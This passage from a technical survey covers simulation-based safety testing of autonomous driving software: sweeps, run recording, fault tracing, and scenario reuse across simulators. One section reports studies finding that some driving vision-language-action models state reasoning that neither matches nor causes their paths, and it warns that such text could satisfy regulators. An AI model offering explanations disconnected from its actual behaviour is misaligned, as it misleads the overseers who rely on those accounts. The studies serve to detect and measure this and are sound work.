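*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used TeraSim to test Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. The paper estimated one crash every 330 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate, from about 3,500 simulated laps of a test site in Michigan. The simulated human drivers in the surrounding traffic crashed about as often as real drivers in Michigan, at 2.93 and 3.00 times per million miles respectively. But the driving software received the true positions of other road users, so the estimate leaves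 out crashes that perception errors would cause.

The same study also includes a conventional cut-in test. The researchers derived 36 test cases of low, medium and high risk from 11,701 recorded cut-ins, and ran each three times. Autoware passed all 108 runs, mostly by reacting more cautiously than a human would. The test shows that the system can handle a cut-in, but not how often it crashes in traffic. It also could not have revealed the faults that appeared during the laps. At one roundabout, for instance, the vehicle replanned its path around another car and then got stuck, but only when the two cars were in a particular relative position.

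Importance sampling helps more when the system is safer. At Autoware's crash rate, plain random driving would need about 33,000 simulated miles to estimate that rate with a relative error of 10%, which is feasible. For a system as safe as a human driver, it would need 33 million miles.

Some newer methods try to find failures and estimate their rate in the same sweep. *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling* (Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues, Waymo, 2024) presents a method that directs more runs to regions where a statistical model predicts poor performance. On real driving data, it found ten times as many issues as random sampling or ordinary importance sampling. The variance of its rate estimates was one-sixth that of importance sampling and one-fifteenth that of random sampling, so random sampling would need 15 times as many runs to be as precise.

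All these estimates describe simulated traffic. If the distribution p(x) is wrong, the weights are wrong too, and more runs make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

### Running a sweep on many machines

Runs in a grid or random sample are independent, so 100 machines can finish the 2,880-run cut-in sweep in about 23 minutes instead of the 38 hours it takes on one. A search is harder to speed up. An evolutionary algorithm can run a generation of 40 variants at once, but it has to wait for the slowest run before it creates the next generation. Basic Bayesian optimisation chooses one run at a time, although some versions propose several.

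*ViSTA* (Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues, 2021), a framework for testing Apollo, automates sweeps in a simple way. Engineers can enter any parameter of a manoeuvre as a distribution, and the program draws values from it to generate the variants. A script then runs the variants one after another and writes the results to tables. A test fails if the vehicle does not reach its destination within a time limit, whatever the reason. The limit prevents one stuck run from blocking the batch, but the toolset should also store the reason for the failure, because an overcautious vehicle and a frozen simulator need different fixes.

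TeraSim exchanges data with the vehicle simulator and the driving software through a shared database, and each program runs at its own pace. This makes it easy to spread the work over several cloud machines, but engineers also need a synchronous mode to reproduce a particular failure.

Ending runs early saves money. Liu and colleagues end most of their tests as soon as a collision has occurred or is no longer possible. In the example cut-in, the closest approach comes 2.4 s after the lane change, so most of a 30 s run is uneventful driving. A run can be cut short only if no criterion depends on the part left out. For example, a rule that gives the ego vehicle 10 s to restore its following distance requires all 10 s.

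Ending a whole batch early is riskier. If engineers check the failure rate after every 100 runs and stop when it looks low enough, they tend to stop after a lucky streak and report a rate that is too low. They should fix the number of runs in advance or use a statistical method designed for repeated checks. If they are only searching for failures, they can stop whenever they have found enough.

In a sweep of thousands of runs, some will fail for technical reasons, such as a machine shutting down. The toolset should save the parameters, random seeds and software versions before each run and the result after it, so that a restarted sweep repeats only the missing runs. To resume a search, it also needs to save the search algorithm's current population or statistical model and the state of the random number generator. A variant that crashes the simulator every time should stay in the results,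 marked as invalid. If the simulator crashes mostly in heavy traffic, dropping those runs would remove the hardest tests and make the vehicle look safer than it is.

Finally, the toolset has to group similar failures, because nobody can examine them all. The 1,280 failures in the example sweep all occur because the ego vehicle needs more distance than it has. A simple program can group failures by collision type and neighbouring parameter values.

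Warner and colleagues grouped 300 AST failures by their sensor errors. They used principal component analysis to find the main ways the error sequences differed, much as SVD did for cut-ins. K-means clustering then sorted these patterns into three groups, and the team reconstructed a typical error sequence from each. When they fed these sequences back into the simulator, the truck crashed in every scenario they tried. Engineers can therefore test a repair against three short sequences instead of many failures. The sequences leave out some of the differences between failures, because the first three patterns explained only 40% of the variation in the errors along the road.

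Late recognition and slow brakes can produce the same collision at the same speed, and repairing one would leave the other in place. Engineers should therefore examine several runs from each group before deciding on a repair.

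## Observability: what each run must record and how failures are traced

To tell late recognition from slow brakes, an engineer needs to know what happened inside the driving software as well as on the road.

### Three records on one clock

A complete run record combines three sources:

- ground truth from the simulator, meaning the position, speed and size of every road user and the state of every traffic light
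- the driving software's view, meaning what it detected, how it expected others to move and what it planned
- the ego vehicle's behaviour, meaning the commands it received and how it then moved

*DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes where the first two come from. Simulators such as CARLA have a recorder for ground truth. Most driving systems consist of modules, separate programs for tasks such as perception and planning, which exchange messages over a shared channel called a message bus. A recording program can capture these messages from the bus without any change to the modules.

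All three records need the same clock, normally the simulator's. If two clocks differ by 0.1 s, the gap in the example cut-in appears wrong by a metre, and a correct detection looks like an error. Each message also needs two timestamps, one for when the sensor captured the data and one for when the module published its result, because the difference between them is the processing delay.

To repeat the run, engineers also need its parameter values, its random seeds, and the versions of the driving software, simulator, map and models. EU approval rules require a link between data and tool versions. The meaning of each entry must also stay fixed. *AutonomyLens* (Agrawal, Garapati and Zhang, 2026), a paper on drones, calls this an engineering contract, because the same measurements can have different causes in different operating modes. For example, if an update changed "distance" from bumper-to-bumper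 to centre-to-centre, the same gap would be recorded as a car's length longer.

### Tracing a failed cut-in

The table shows an invented trace of the cut-in that ends with a gap of 12 m. The perception module passes an object to the prediction module only after tracking it for 0.5 s.

| Time since the lane change began | Gap | On the road | In the driving software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 32 m | The other car starts to move over | Perception detects and tracks it |
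| 0.7 s | 25 m | Its side crosses the lane marking | Perception relabels it as a van and starts a new track |
| 0.7 to 1.9 s | 25 to 13 m | It continues to move over | The label keeps changing, and each change starts a new track |
| 2.4 s | 8 m | It is in the ego vehicle's lane | Prediction receives the car again and expects it to stay in the lane |
| 2.5 s | 7 m | | Planning orders full braking |
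| 2.75 s | 4.5 m | The ego vehicle starts to slow | |
| 3.3 s | 0 m | Collision at 6.8 m/s | |

An engineer can read the trace in the order the software processes data. The other car was present and in plain view, and perception detected it in every image. But perception did not track it continuously, so for 1.7 s the prediction module had no car whose merge it could predict. Planning commanded braking 0.1 s after the car reappeared in the tracking output, and the brakes took another 0.25 s to act.

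The main problem was that prediction recognised the merge too late. If the brakes had acted at once, braking would have started at a gap of 7 m, and the cars would still have collided at 4 m/s. If prediction had recognised the merge at 1 s, braking would have started at 1.35 s, even with the same later delays. The gap would then have been 18.5 m, more than twice the 8.3 m needed.

A similar error contributed to the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test vehicle in 2018. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (Wan, Huai et al., 2024) summarises the official investigation. The software detected the pedestrian 5.2 s before the impact but treated her as static. Changes in her classification cleared her tracking history, so the software predicted her path wrongly, and it recognised an emergency only 1.2 s before the impact.

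Wan and colleagues point out that even such a detailed trace does not show whether the prediction module had a fault of its own, or whether the planner could have handled a pedestrian crossing there at all.

Comparing the code that runs in passing and failing tests, a common way to debug ordinary software, does not help much with autonomous driving systems. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shaw, Pennada and colleagues, 2026) explains that each module runs hundreds or thousands of times in one test, and its outputs influence the next sensor inputs. A single pass or fail result for the whole run cannot identify which of those executions went wrong.

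### Replacing a module's output with ground truth

In simulation, engineers can find out what would have happened in a failed run if one module had made no errors. The simulator has the true position of every road user, so it can repeat the run with those positions in place of the perception module's output. If the repeated run passes, perception errors contributed to the failure.

Wan and colleagues automated this method:

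1. Give the planner ideal inputs and carry out its plans perfectly. If the vehicle still fails, the planner is responsible.
2. Otherwise, replace the output of one other module at a time until the run passes.
3. Find the last message from that module whose correction would still have prevented the failure. To do so, correct all messages from the middle of the run onwards. If the run passes, search the later half, and if it fails, search the earlier half.

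A module that runs ten times a second produces 600 to 1,200 outputs in a test of one to two minutes, so the search takes about ten runs. On real bugs and deliberately inserted faults, the tool always identified the right module and found the right message in more than 98% of cases.

The planner needs different treatment because there is no single correct plan to substitute for its output. Wan and colleagues look for the first plan that breaks a driving rule. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* instead reruns the last moments before the failure with a modified planner.

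In the cut-in scenario, using the true tracks from the start would prevent the crash. The vehicle has to start braking by 2.37 s, and the delays after perception add up to 0.35 s, so the search would return the perception message at 2.0 s, the last point at which correct tracks could prevent the crash. The fault began 1.3 s earlier, so the engineer still has to follow the trace back from that message to where the error started.

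Substitution can mislead when several parts contribute to a failure. For example, the ego vehicle might start braking 0.75 s after the lane change ends, with separate faults in perception and control each causing 0.3 s of this delay.

| Gap | Latest braking that avoids a crash | Correcting one fault (0.45 s) | Correcting both (0.15 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 0.37 s | Crash | No crash |
| 14 m | 0.57 s | No crash | No crash |

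At 12 m, replacing only one module does not prevent the crash. At 14 m, replacing either module prevents it, so a program that stops at the first success identifies only one of them as a cause. Engineers should therefore try replacing each module individually, and then pairs of modules if no single replacement works.

The substitute should leave out hidden objects and keep the normal processing delay. If it includes a car hidden behind a van, or arrives without any delay, it will prevent crashes that no real perception system could.

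In *Simulation Driven Design and Test for Safety of AI Based Autonomous Vehicles*, Singh, Hari and colleagues propose starting with a perfect view of the world and adding errors until the vehicle becomes unsafe, which shows how accurate perception has to be in that scenario. They estimate that a simple simulator could be 100 to 1,000 times faster than a detailed one because these runs need no images.

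### How much to record

Wan and colleagues report that modules in Apollo usually run at least 10 times a second, and some run 100 times. Each run should store every message as a module publishes it, because sampling the bus ten times a second could shift an event by up to 0.1 s, or one metre in the cut-in, and could miss a brief loss of tracking.

Camera images take up most of the storage. Singh and colleagues mention cameras with 2 to 8 million pixels and 30 images a second. At three bytes per pixel, a 2-million-pixel camera produces 180 MB a second, or 5.4 GB in a 30 s run. A planning message with 1,000 numbers of eight bytes each, sent ten times a second, takes 2.4 MB per run. Over the 2,880-run sweep, one camera produces about 16 TB of images, compared with 7 GB for the plans. Compression makes the image files smaller, but if it loses detail, the stored images no longer match what the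 software received.

It is sensible to keep the messages and ground truth from every run and regenerate the images when someone needs them, provided the simulator can repeat runs exactly. If it can't, the toolset can hold the latest images in memory and save them only when a trigger occurs. Saving ten seconds of images for each of the 1,280 failures in the sweep would take 2.3 TB per camera. Ten seconds is a reasonable minimum because the Uber software had already misclassified the pedestrian more than five seconds before the impact. The triggers should include near misses, and the toolset should also save some ordinary runs for comparison.

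Recording can itself change the result. When Huai and colleagues added code to Apollo's planner to save its inputs, each planning cycle took 50 ms (23%) longer. In the cut-in, that delay amounts to half a metre. If the simulator waits for the driving software, the extra time only slows the test down, but in hardware-in-the-loop tests it changes how the vehicle drives.

An alternative is to record the message bus and work out the planner's inputs afterwards. For each plan, a program looks for the messages the planner had probably received by then, runs the planner on them, and checks whether it produces the same plan. Listening to the planner's inputs adds little load, but recording raw sensor data this way can slow the system down.

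Huai and colleagues tested the use of reconstructed planner inputs on 658 simulated collisions. In nine ordinary reruns of each scenario, only 471 collisions (72%) recurred every time. With the reconstructed inputs, the planner produced the faulty plan every time for all 658 collisions. An engineer can therefore study a failure that rarely recurs. But this is an open-loop test, so even if a repaired planner no longer produces the faulty plan, the engineer still has to check in closed loop that the vehicle drives safely.

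### Separating simulator errors from driving errors

Automatic validity checks catch many broken runs before anyone judges them. For the rest, engineers can look for the first point where the records contradict each other.

To trace a failure, engineers first compare the scenario file with ground truth to see whether the other car moved as instructed. They then compare ground truth with the images. If the car is 25 m ahead with nothing in between but does not appear in the image, the error is in the simulator's rendering, not the perception module. Finally, they compare the commands with the ego vehicle's motion. Deceleration of 12 m/s² on a wet road points to an error in the vehicle model. The varying collision counts at the street barrier in CARLA were also a simulator error.

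If the records agree and the software had usable data in time, the driving software was at fault. The cause is harder to identify when the detector misses a car that is clearly visible in a simulated image, because the detector may be weak or the image may differ from real ones in a way that people do not notice. Engineers can check by running the detector on real images of similar cut-ins.

### Automated diagnosis

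*Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents HINT, a tool that uses language models to trace a failure in Apollo back to the faulty code without any reruns.

HINT first puts all messages on one timeline and uses signal temporal logic to find when the vehicle broke a rule. It also draws the scene from above and describes it in words. A language model then proposes which module might be responsible, and the tool checks each proposal against the trace. An abnormal output may be the original fault, a consequence of an earlier one, an attempt to compensate for one, or irrelevant. After choosing a module, HINT compares what the documentation requires with what the code does, and ranks the most suspicious parts.

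A real bug shows why failures are difficult to trace. The ego vehicle stayed behind an almost stationary car that it had room to overtake. The cause was a wrong condition in the prediction module, which has more than 29,000 lines of code. The condition discarded the correct prediction for the other car, which made the planner seem too cautious.

Zheng and colleagues tested HINT on 63 inserted faults and nine real bugs. Claude Code, a general coding assistant, used the same main language model as HINT and received the failure record, the documentation and the code.

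| Faulty class (a unit of code) among the first five suggestions | HINT | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted faults (63) | 67% | 29% |
| Real bugs (9) | 78% | 56% |

HINT also identified the right module for eight of the nine real bugs, but for only three without the scene description. The result for inserted faults is stronger evidence of an advantage over the general assistant, because 78% and 56% of nine real bugs are seven and five, a difference of only two bugs.

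The test was also easier than everyday debugging. Every failure occurred within five seconds of the fault, none came from perception, and HINT assumes that one module is mainly responsible. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), a paper on diagnosing faults in self-driving heavy vehicles from recordings alone, cites a study of 221 robotics bugs. Failures in that study often involved several components, even when the repair changed only one file. Agrawal and colleagues warn that language models may invent a neat explanation for a failure with several causes. They recommend that each diagnosis refer to particular signals and times, and that it include a further test that could prove it wrong.

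### When there are no modules to inspect

An end-to-end driving system is a neural network, or several trained together, that turns sensor data into a planned path or driving commands. The millions of numbers it computes between input and output have no fixed meaning, so there may be no list of detected cars to compare with ground truth and no intermediate message to replace to trace a failure. Shaw and colleagues left such systems out of their review of debugging partly for this reason.

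Developers can get more information out of these networks by training them to produce auxiliary outputs, such as the positions of other cars, alongside the path. They can also use probing, in which a small separate model predicts a fact, such as whether the car on the left is merging, from the network's internal numbers. Both methods can show that the information is in the network, but not that the network used it to choose the path.

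Some recent systems state their reasoning in words before they produce a path, for example "slow down because a car is cutting in". The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) notes that some designs produce both the text and the path from the same visual features, without making the path explicitly depend on the text. It suggests checking that the path changes predictably when a critical object disappears from the reasoning.

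In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested four models by changing the meaning of each model's reasoning, for instance from "nudge left" to "nudge right", and measuring how far the path moved. They subtracted the effect of a harmless rewording and compared the rest with the effect of blanking the cameras. In Alpamayo-1.5, an NVIDIA model, the most effective change of meaning moved the path 19% as far as blanking the cameras did. Two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, responded more to missing or meaningless text (16% on average) than to text with a different meaning (3%).

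They also checked whether the models went in the direction they had stated.

| Model | Path ended on the stated side |
|---|---|
| AutoVLA, on two data sets | 187 of 202 scenes and 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 71 of 155 |

The Alpamayo models' reasoning matched their paths no better than chance. The measure may understate the match, since a car that nudges slightly right on a left-hand bend can still end up on the left. AutoVLA's reasoning usually matched its path, but changing the meaning of that reasoning had little effect on where it drove, so an explanation can accurately describe behaviour without causing it.

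*Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) cites a related result in which small changes to the images altered Alpamayo-R1's driving, sometimes enough to cause a collision, while its stated reasons stayed the same. The paper's own method checks each stated fact against the scene and records which statement changed the path.

Counterfactual runs give more direct evidence because they need only the system's inputs and outputs. The engineer changes one thing in the scene, such as removing another car or its shadow, and repeats the run. Manalu and colleagues did this by editing recorded images, and had to discard scenes where traces of a removed car remained, such as the glow of its tail lights. A simulator leaves no such traces because it can remove the car from the simulated world itself. If the ego vehicle brakes late for a white van but on time for a blue one in otherwise identical runs, the colour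 caused the delay. The engineer then knows what to test and what training data to add, though not which part of the network is responsible.

The global UN rules adopted in June 2026 require vehicles to carry data recording systems, according to S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems*. In a later update to UN discussions on end-to-end driving, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan reported broad agreement among governments and industry that explainability and root-cause analysis are important. They also agreed that UN Regulation 185, which contains the new rules, generally applies to end-to-end systems and that these should not be a special case. Japan proposed studying how explainability could help find causes and correct faults, then discussing whether to amend the regulation or its guidance. If regulators accepted stated reasoning as an explanation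 without counterfactual tests, a system like AutoVLA could satisfy them with text that has little influence on its driving.

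## Reuse of scenarios, models and results

After engineers fix a failure, they usually keep the test and run it on every later version of the software. They also reuse maps, models, criteria and sometimes old results. This saves work, but a part that was right for one test can be wrong for another without causing an error message. Each reused part therefore needs a fixed specification of its input and output data (an interface) and a statement of the conditions in which it is valid.

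| What engineers reuse | What the interface must fix | What they must state about its valid range |
|---|---|---|
| Map | Coordinates, lane numbers, connections between lanes | Survey date, accuracy, missing features such as slopes |
| Road-user model | What it receives, what motion it returns, time step | Speeds and situations in which it matches real behaviour |
| Sensor model | Form and timing of its detections, mounting position | Sensor type, distances, weather |
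| Scenario | Units, reference points, meaning of each parameter | Parameter ranges, kind of road it needs |
| Pass/fail criterion | Quantities it reads and how often | Situations in which its limits make sense |
| Regression suite (tests repeated after each change) | Versions of all its tests, number of repeats | ODD, and the software behaviour it was built to test |
| Old result | Versions of everything in the run | Changes that leave the result valid |

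### What passes across the main interfaces

OpenDRIVE is an ASAM file format that describes a road network. The simulator loads the file once, before the run. Each road has a reference line made of straight lines, arcs and other curves. Lanes are numbered outwards from this line, with negative numbers on its right and positive numbers on its left, and their widths can vary along the road. The file also contains slopes, signs, traffic light positions and lane connections at junctions, but no moving objects.

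The Open Simulation Interface (OSI), also from ASAM, defines messages that pass between models while the simulation runs. At each step, the simulator can send a sensor model the true position, size and speed of every object nearby. The sensor model returns a similar message with what the sensor would have detected, which may contain errors and leave out some objects.

The Functional Mock-up Interface (FMI), from the Modelica Association, lets a simulator run a model built with another tool. The supplier packs the compiled model into a file with a list of its inputs, outputs and parameters, and can keep the equations secret. In FMI's co-simulation mode, the simulator sets the inputs of a brake model, such as pedal position, advances the model by one step, and reads the outputs. Inputs usually stay constant during a step, so with steps of 0.1 s a braking command can take effect up to 0.1 s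 late, a delay equivalent to a metre in the cut-in.

FMI defines how a value passes between programs but not what it means in traffic. OSI defines that meaning for road users and sensors, so engineers often package a sensor model as an FMI file that exchanges OSI messages.

Mistakes remain possible when data passes from one standard to another. OpenSCENARIO gives a vehicle's position at its rear axle, while OSI gives it at the centre of the vehicle's bounding box. Suppose a tool reads an OpenSCENARIO position as an OSI position, and the rear axle is 1.4 m behind the centre of the ego vehicle but 3 m behind the centre of a truck ahead. The ego vehicle then appears 1.4 m too far back and the truck 3 m too far back, so the gap is 1.6 m too short. If both vehicles were identical cars, the errors would cancel out and the test would not reveal the mistake.

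### Translating between tools

Standards help two tools share scenarios only when both use the same one. Scenic reads OpenDRIVE maps, but the driving software Autoware and its simulator AWSIM use Lanelet2, a format that stores a lane as two rows of boundary points. *VAST* (Ito and Azumi, 2026) connects Scenic to both with a translator that joins the boundary points into lane areas, labels areas such as intersections and crosswalks, and works out the direction of travel from the connections between lanes. An engineer can then write "place a car in the intersection" in Scenic and run the result with Autoware.

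The tools also had to share a clock, so in VAST, AWSIM advances by one step only when Scenic requests it. Autoware's behaviour still varied between runs, so Ito and Azumi ran each condition 50 times to measure how information from roadside sensors affected collisions.

In a separate test at a blind intersection, 20 of 25 scenarios became dangerous when a constraint made Scenic place the crossing car near the intersection, compared with 10 of 25 when it could place the car anywhere on the approach. The constraints therefore worked on the translated map. The experiment did not test whether the same scenario would unfold the same way in another simulator.

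AutonomyLens (Agrawal et al.) proposes a more general translator for drones. Developers would store each scenario in a simulator-independent form, and a language model would convert it into the settings and commands of the chosen simulator. The design is at an early stage and has no experimental results yet.

The main danger is that a translated scenario runs but changes the test, for instance by measuring the 25 m gap between the cars' centres instead of their bumpers. Agrawal and colleagues want developers to review the model's output. Engineers can also replace the driving software with a scripted car, run the scenario in both simulators and compare the positions of all road users over time.

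### The cut-in in four new settings

On another map, the XML event from the section on controllability works wherever there is a free neighbouring lane, because it specifies the target lane relative to the ego vehicle. But if the starting positions specify lane −2, the other car may start on the hard shoulder of the new road. The version that starts 125 m ahead also needs about 375 m of road before the closest approach. Even on a suitable road, a 5% downhill slope reduces the deceleration by about 0.5 m/s² and raises the gap needed from 15.8 to 16.6 m, so a cut-in at 16 m that passed on the level road would fail.

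Changing the vehicle affects the result more. In *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates*, Bombarda, Carminati and colleagues (2026) simulated seven vehicles with maximum decelerations from 6.0 to 11.6 m/s². With a reaction time of 0.75 s, their sedan with the weakest brakes needs a gap of 15.8 m, while their pickup truck, at 9.3 m/s², needs only 12.9 m. The sedan would therefore crash in a cut-in at 14 m that the pickup truck would pass. The highest deceleration, for a small city car, is about 1.2 g, more than ordinary tyres usually deliver, so a developer should check it before relying on a pass.

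A vehicle model is also valid only under certain conditions. ISO 19365, listed on the European information site Connected Automated Driving, is a standard for validating a simulation against a real car in an abrupt steering test and then applying the simulation to variants of that car. A model that passes this test may still simulate straight-line emergency braking inaccurately.

In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the simulator has to keep up with a control unit that runs in real time. VAST's simulations ran at 0.38 times real-time speed with one other vehicle and 0.20 times with 16, so they would be too slow. Engineers may have to simplify the images or the traffic, which changes the test. They also can no longer pause the simulation until the software finishes its calculation, so the measured reaction time may increase.

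On a test track, a car has to accelerate from rest to 30 m/s, which takes 10 s and 150 m at 3 m/s². A soft target on a remote-controlled platform replaces the other car and may look different to radar and cameras. The speeds also vary slightly between attempts. If the closing speed is 10.5 instead of 10 m/s, the gap needed rises from 15.8 to 17.1 m, and a cut-in at 16.5 m changes from a pass to a crash. A track version of the scenario therefore needs tolerances for both speeds and the gap, and the tester has to record the actual values.

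### Why an old test can lose its value

Suppose version 1 of the software reacts in 0.75 s and brakes at 6 m/s². Version 2 reacts in 0.4 s but brakes at only 4.5 m/s² for comfort.

| Cut-in | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Closing speed 10 m/s, gap 15.5 m | Needs 15.8 m, crashes | Needs 15.1 m, passes |
| Closing speed 16 m/s, gap 34 m | Needs 33.3 m, passes | Needs 34.8 m, crashes |

A test suite containing only version 1's failures includes the first cut-in but not the second. Version 2 passes that suite even though it performs worse than version 1 at closing speeds above about 12.6 m/s.

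*Re-Using Concrete Test Scenarios Generally Is a Bad Idea* (Hauer, Pretschner and Holzmüller, 2020) demonstrated the problem with reusing concrete scenarios in a simulated lane change behind another car. The paper tested three variants of one system. System A planned to stay 0.5 s behind the other car, and system B planned for 1.2 s. System C was system B with a gentler speed controller. For each system, a genetic algorithm used 400 runs to find the most dangerous concrete scenario. The paper then tested every system in all three scenarios and measured how many metres remained before the car broke its safety distance.

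| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario found for A | −14.0 m | +5.6 m | −3.1 m |
| Scenario found for B | +2.6 m | +2.8 m | −3.0 m |
| Scenario found for C | +20.2 m | +20.5 m | −4.2 m |

System A came 14 m too close in its own scenario but kept its distance in the other two, so a developer who reused only those two would have missed the fault. In more complex traffic, a reused test may not produce the intended manoeuvre. For example, a more cautious version of the system may treat a gap as too narrow and never change lanes.

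The example is weaker evidence against ordinary regression testing. If A, B and C were successive versions of one system, the scenario kept from A would have exposed the fault in C. Each "suite" also contained only one scenario. The result is more worrying for developers who take tests from another system, a shared catalogue or a recorded drive. Pretschner, Hauer and Schmidt later argued that testing with recorded drives is generally equivalent to random testing, because a situation that was difficult for the recording vehicle may be easy for the vehicle being tested.

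Hauer and colleagues accept reusing a concrete scenario if there is a good argument that it is still demanding, for instance because the driving behaviour has not changed. Otherwise they recommend reusing the logical scenario and searching it again for each version. At the 47 s and 1.6 cents per run reported for the truck simulation, a search of 400 runs takes about five hours on one machine and costs $6.40, so cost is not a good reason to skip the search when there are only a few dozen logical scenarios.

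Old concrete scenarios are still useful alongside a new search because they can be used to compare two versions in identical situations and can serve as starting points for the search. The suite should include near misses as well as failures. In the example, version 1 passed the cut-in at 34 m with only 0.7 m to spare, and keeping that scenario would have exposed the failure in version 2.

### Tuning the software to the suite

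A fixed scenario suite also loses value when engineers use its results to improve the software. They may change a threshold until the software passes the stored cut-in at 12 m, without fixing the late recognition that would cause a crash at 11 or 13 m.

The same thing can happen without deliberate tuning. A system that fails 3% of cut-ins has about a 5% chance of passing 100 random ones. If a team tests 20 such versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes all 100 is 62%. Using the 3/n rule, the team would report with 95% confidence that this version fails at most 3% of cut-ins. But the rule applies only to a version chosen before the test, and the team picked this one from 20 after seeing the results.

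The usual remedy is to keep some tests hidden from the engineers who develop the software. For the cut-in, a separate team can draw new parameter values from the logical scenario and use them only for release decisions. Each time the team explains a failure to the developers, the failed test becomes less independent, so the team has to replace used tests with new ones. It should also report how many software versions it has tested.

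### The same tests in different simulators

If a failure depends on the details of one simulator, reusing the test will repeat the mistake. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) tested a pedestrian warning system in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, using the same software and a deliberately simple scene with one car and one pedestrian. They searched for 400 dangerous scenarios in each simulator, then ran them in the other. A scenario counted as unsafe if the car hit or nearly hit a pedestrian whom the system had failed to detect.

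Only a third of the scenarios that were unsafe in PreScan were also unsafe in Pro-SiVIC. In most of the others, the pedestrian and the car no longer came close to each other, so the movement models affected the results more than detection did. Of the scenarios that were unsafe in Pro-SiVIC, 90% were also unsafe in PreScan. The only diagnosis supported by both simulators was that the system performed poorly at 72 km/h or more.

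Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023), in *Two is Better Than One*, tested whether two general simulators together predict failures better than one, using a detailed simulator of a small model car as the reference. They grouped roads by curvature and number of turns, and compared failure rates for three lane-keeping networks, each trained in two ways. The correlation with the reference (1 would be a perfect match) was 0.39 to 0.73 for BeamNG, 0.34 to 0.59 for Udacity and 0.42 to 0.71 for both together. The combination had the highest correlation in four of the six cases. It multiplies the two simulators' failure rates, so it produces few false alarms but discards any failure that occurs in only one simulator, even if the failure also occurs in the reference.

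*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* continued this work by searching for failures in two simulators at once. It counted a failure as valid only if the failure recurred in every rerun in the simulators not used in the search. This rule explains part of the joint search's advantage, because failures from the joint search had to recur in only one other simulator, while failures from a single-simulator search had to recur in two.

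In *SimFusion*, the newest comparison of fast and detailed simulators, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) ran 592 scenarios in both kinds with two driving systems, Autoware Mini and FrenetiX. The fast simulators give the software the true positions of other road users and simplify the vehicle's motion.

| What the researchers compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Unsafe in PreScan, also unsafe in Pro-SiVIC | 78 of 229 (34%) |
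| Unsafe in Pro-SiVIC, also unsafe in PreScan | 212 of 236 (90%) |
| Failures from a search in one simulator that were valid | 47% |
| Failures from two separate searches, later combined, that were valid | 65% |
| Failures from a joint search in two simulators that were valid | 70% |
| Same verdict in fast and detailed simulators, Autoware Mini | 78.5% |
| Same verdict in fast and detailed simulators, FrenetiX | 62.3% |

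The last two figures look better than they are, because most of the agreement came from easy scenarios that passed in both simulators. Both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7% of all scenarios, so fewer than one in ten of the scenarios that failed in either simulator failed in both. Reports of simulator agreement should therefore give separate rates for passes and failures.

In a cut-in scenario with Autoware Mini, six searches in the fast simulator, with about 600 runs each, found no failures that were confirmed in the detailed simulator, while searches in the detailed simulator found 129 on average. Sorokin and colleagues trained a program to predict where the two simulators would agree, and used the fast one only there. This method found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as the detailed simulator alone, with 31% fewer detailed runs. It is good for finding failures, but its passes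 in the fast simulator are poor evidence of safety. In a sample of scenarios that had been run only in the fast simulator and passed, 20% of those with a pedestrian and 16% of those with FrenetiX failed in the detailed one.

Simulators that agree may still share an error, but where they disagree, engineers know which scenarios to examine first.

### Scenario databases and versions

A scenario database stores scenarios so that engineers can search and reuse them. *The ConScenD Dataset*, for example, contains concrete scenarios from the highD recordings, sorted by the tests in UN Regulation 157. In *AD-EYE*, Mohan and Törngren (2019) require such a database to be independent of the perception and control software, so that different teams can test different systems against the same scenarios.

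For the same reason, the database should store scenarios separately from test cases, which also specify the expected behaviour and, as Menzel and colleagues point out, the test equipment. The cut-in can then have one entry, linked to separate test cases for software-in-the-loop, hardware-in-the-loop and track testing.

Sharing logical scenarios is harder. *Comparison of Parametrization Approaches for Scenario-Based Testing* notes that there is no agreement on which parameters should define a scenario. One database may give the gap when the lane change begins and another the gap when it ends. If an engineer read the example's 25 m as the gap at the beginning, the cars would be 5 m apart at the end, and braking could not prevent a crash. Each database entry therefore needs to include its parameter definitions, its valid ranges, its source and the part of the ODD it represents.

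A database also needs fixed versions. OpenSCENARIO files can refer to shared catalogues of vehicles and manoeuvres. If someone corrects the length of a car in a catalogue, every scenario that uses that car may change, even though the scenario files haven't. The record of each run should therefore include the catalogue versions, and nobody should overwrite an old version.

### When a change makes old results void

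A result applies to one combination of software, simulator, models, map, scenario and criteria. When one of them changes, the developer has to decide which results still apply.

| Change | Effect on old results |
|---|---|
| New limit in a pass/fail criterion | A program can recalculate the verdicts if the runs recorded the measured values |
| Correction to one road on the map | Runs on that road are void |
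| New brake model in the simulator | Runs in which the ego vehicle braked are void |
| New planner setting | Closed-loop runs that the setting could affect are void, but open-loop perception tests still count |
| Retrained perception network | All runs that used the network are void, because retraining can change its output in any situation |
| Additional data recording | Hardware-in-the-loop runs may be void if the recording slows the software |

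*Automating System Test Case Classification and Prioritization for Use Case-Driven Testing* (2019) divides existing tests into obsolete, retestable and reusable. Obsolete tests do not fit the new product and need changes before they can run. Retestable tests still fit, but engineers must rerun them because the change may have affected the internal system steps they exercise. Reusable tests exercise only steps that remain valid.

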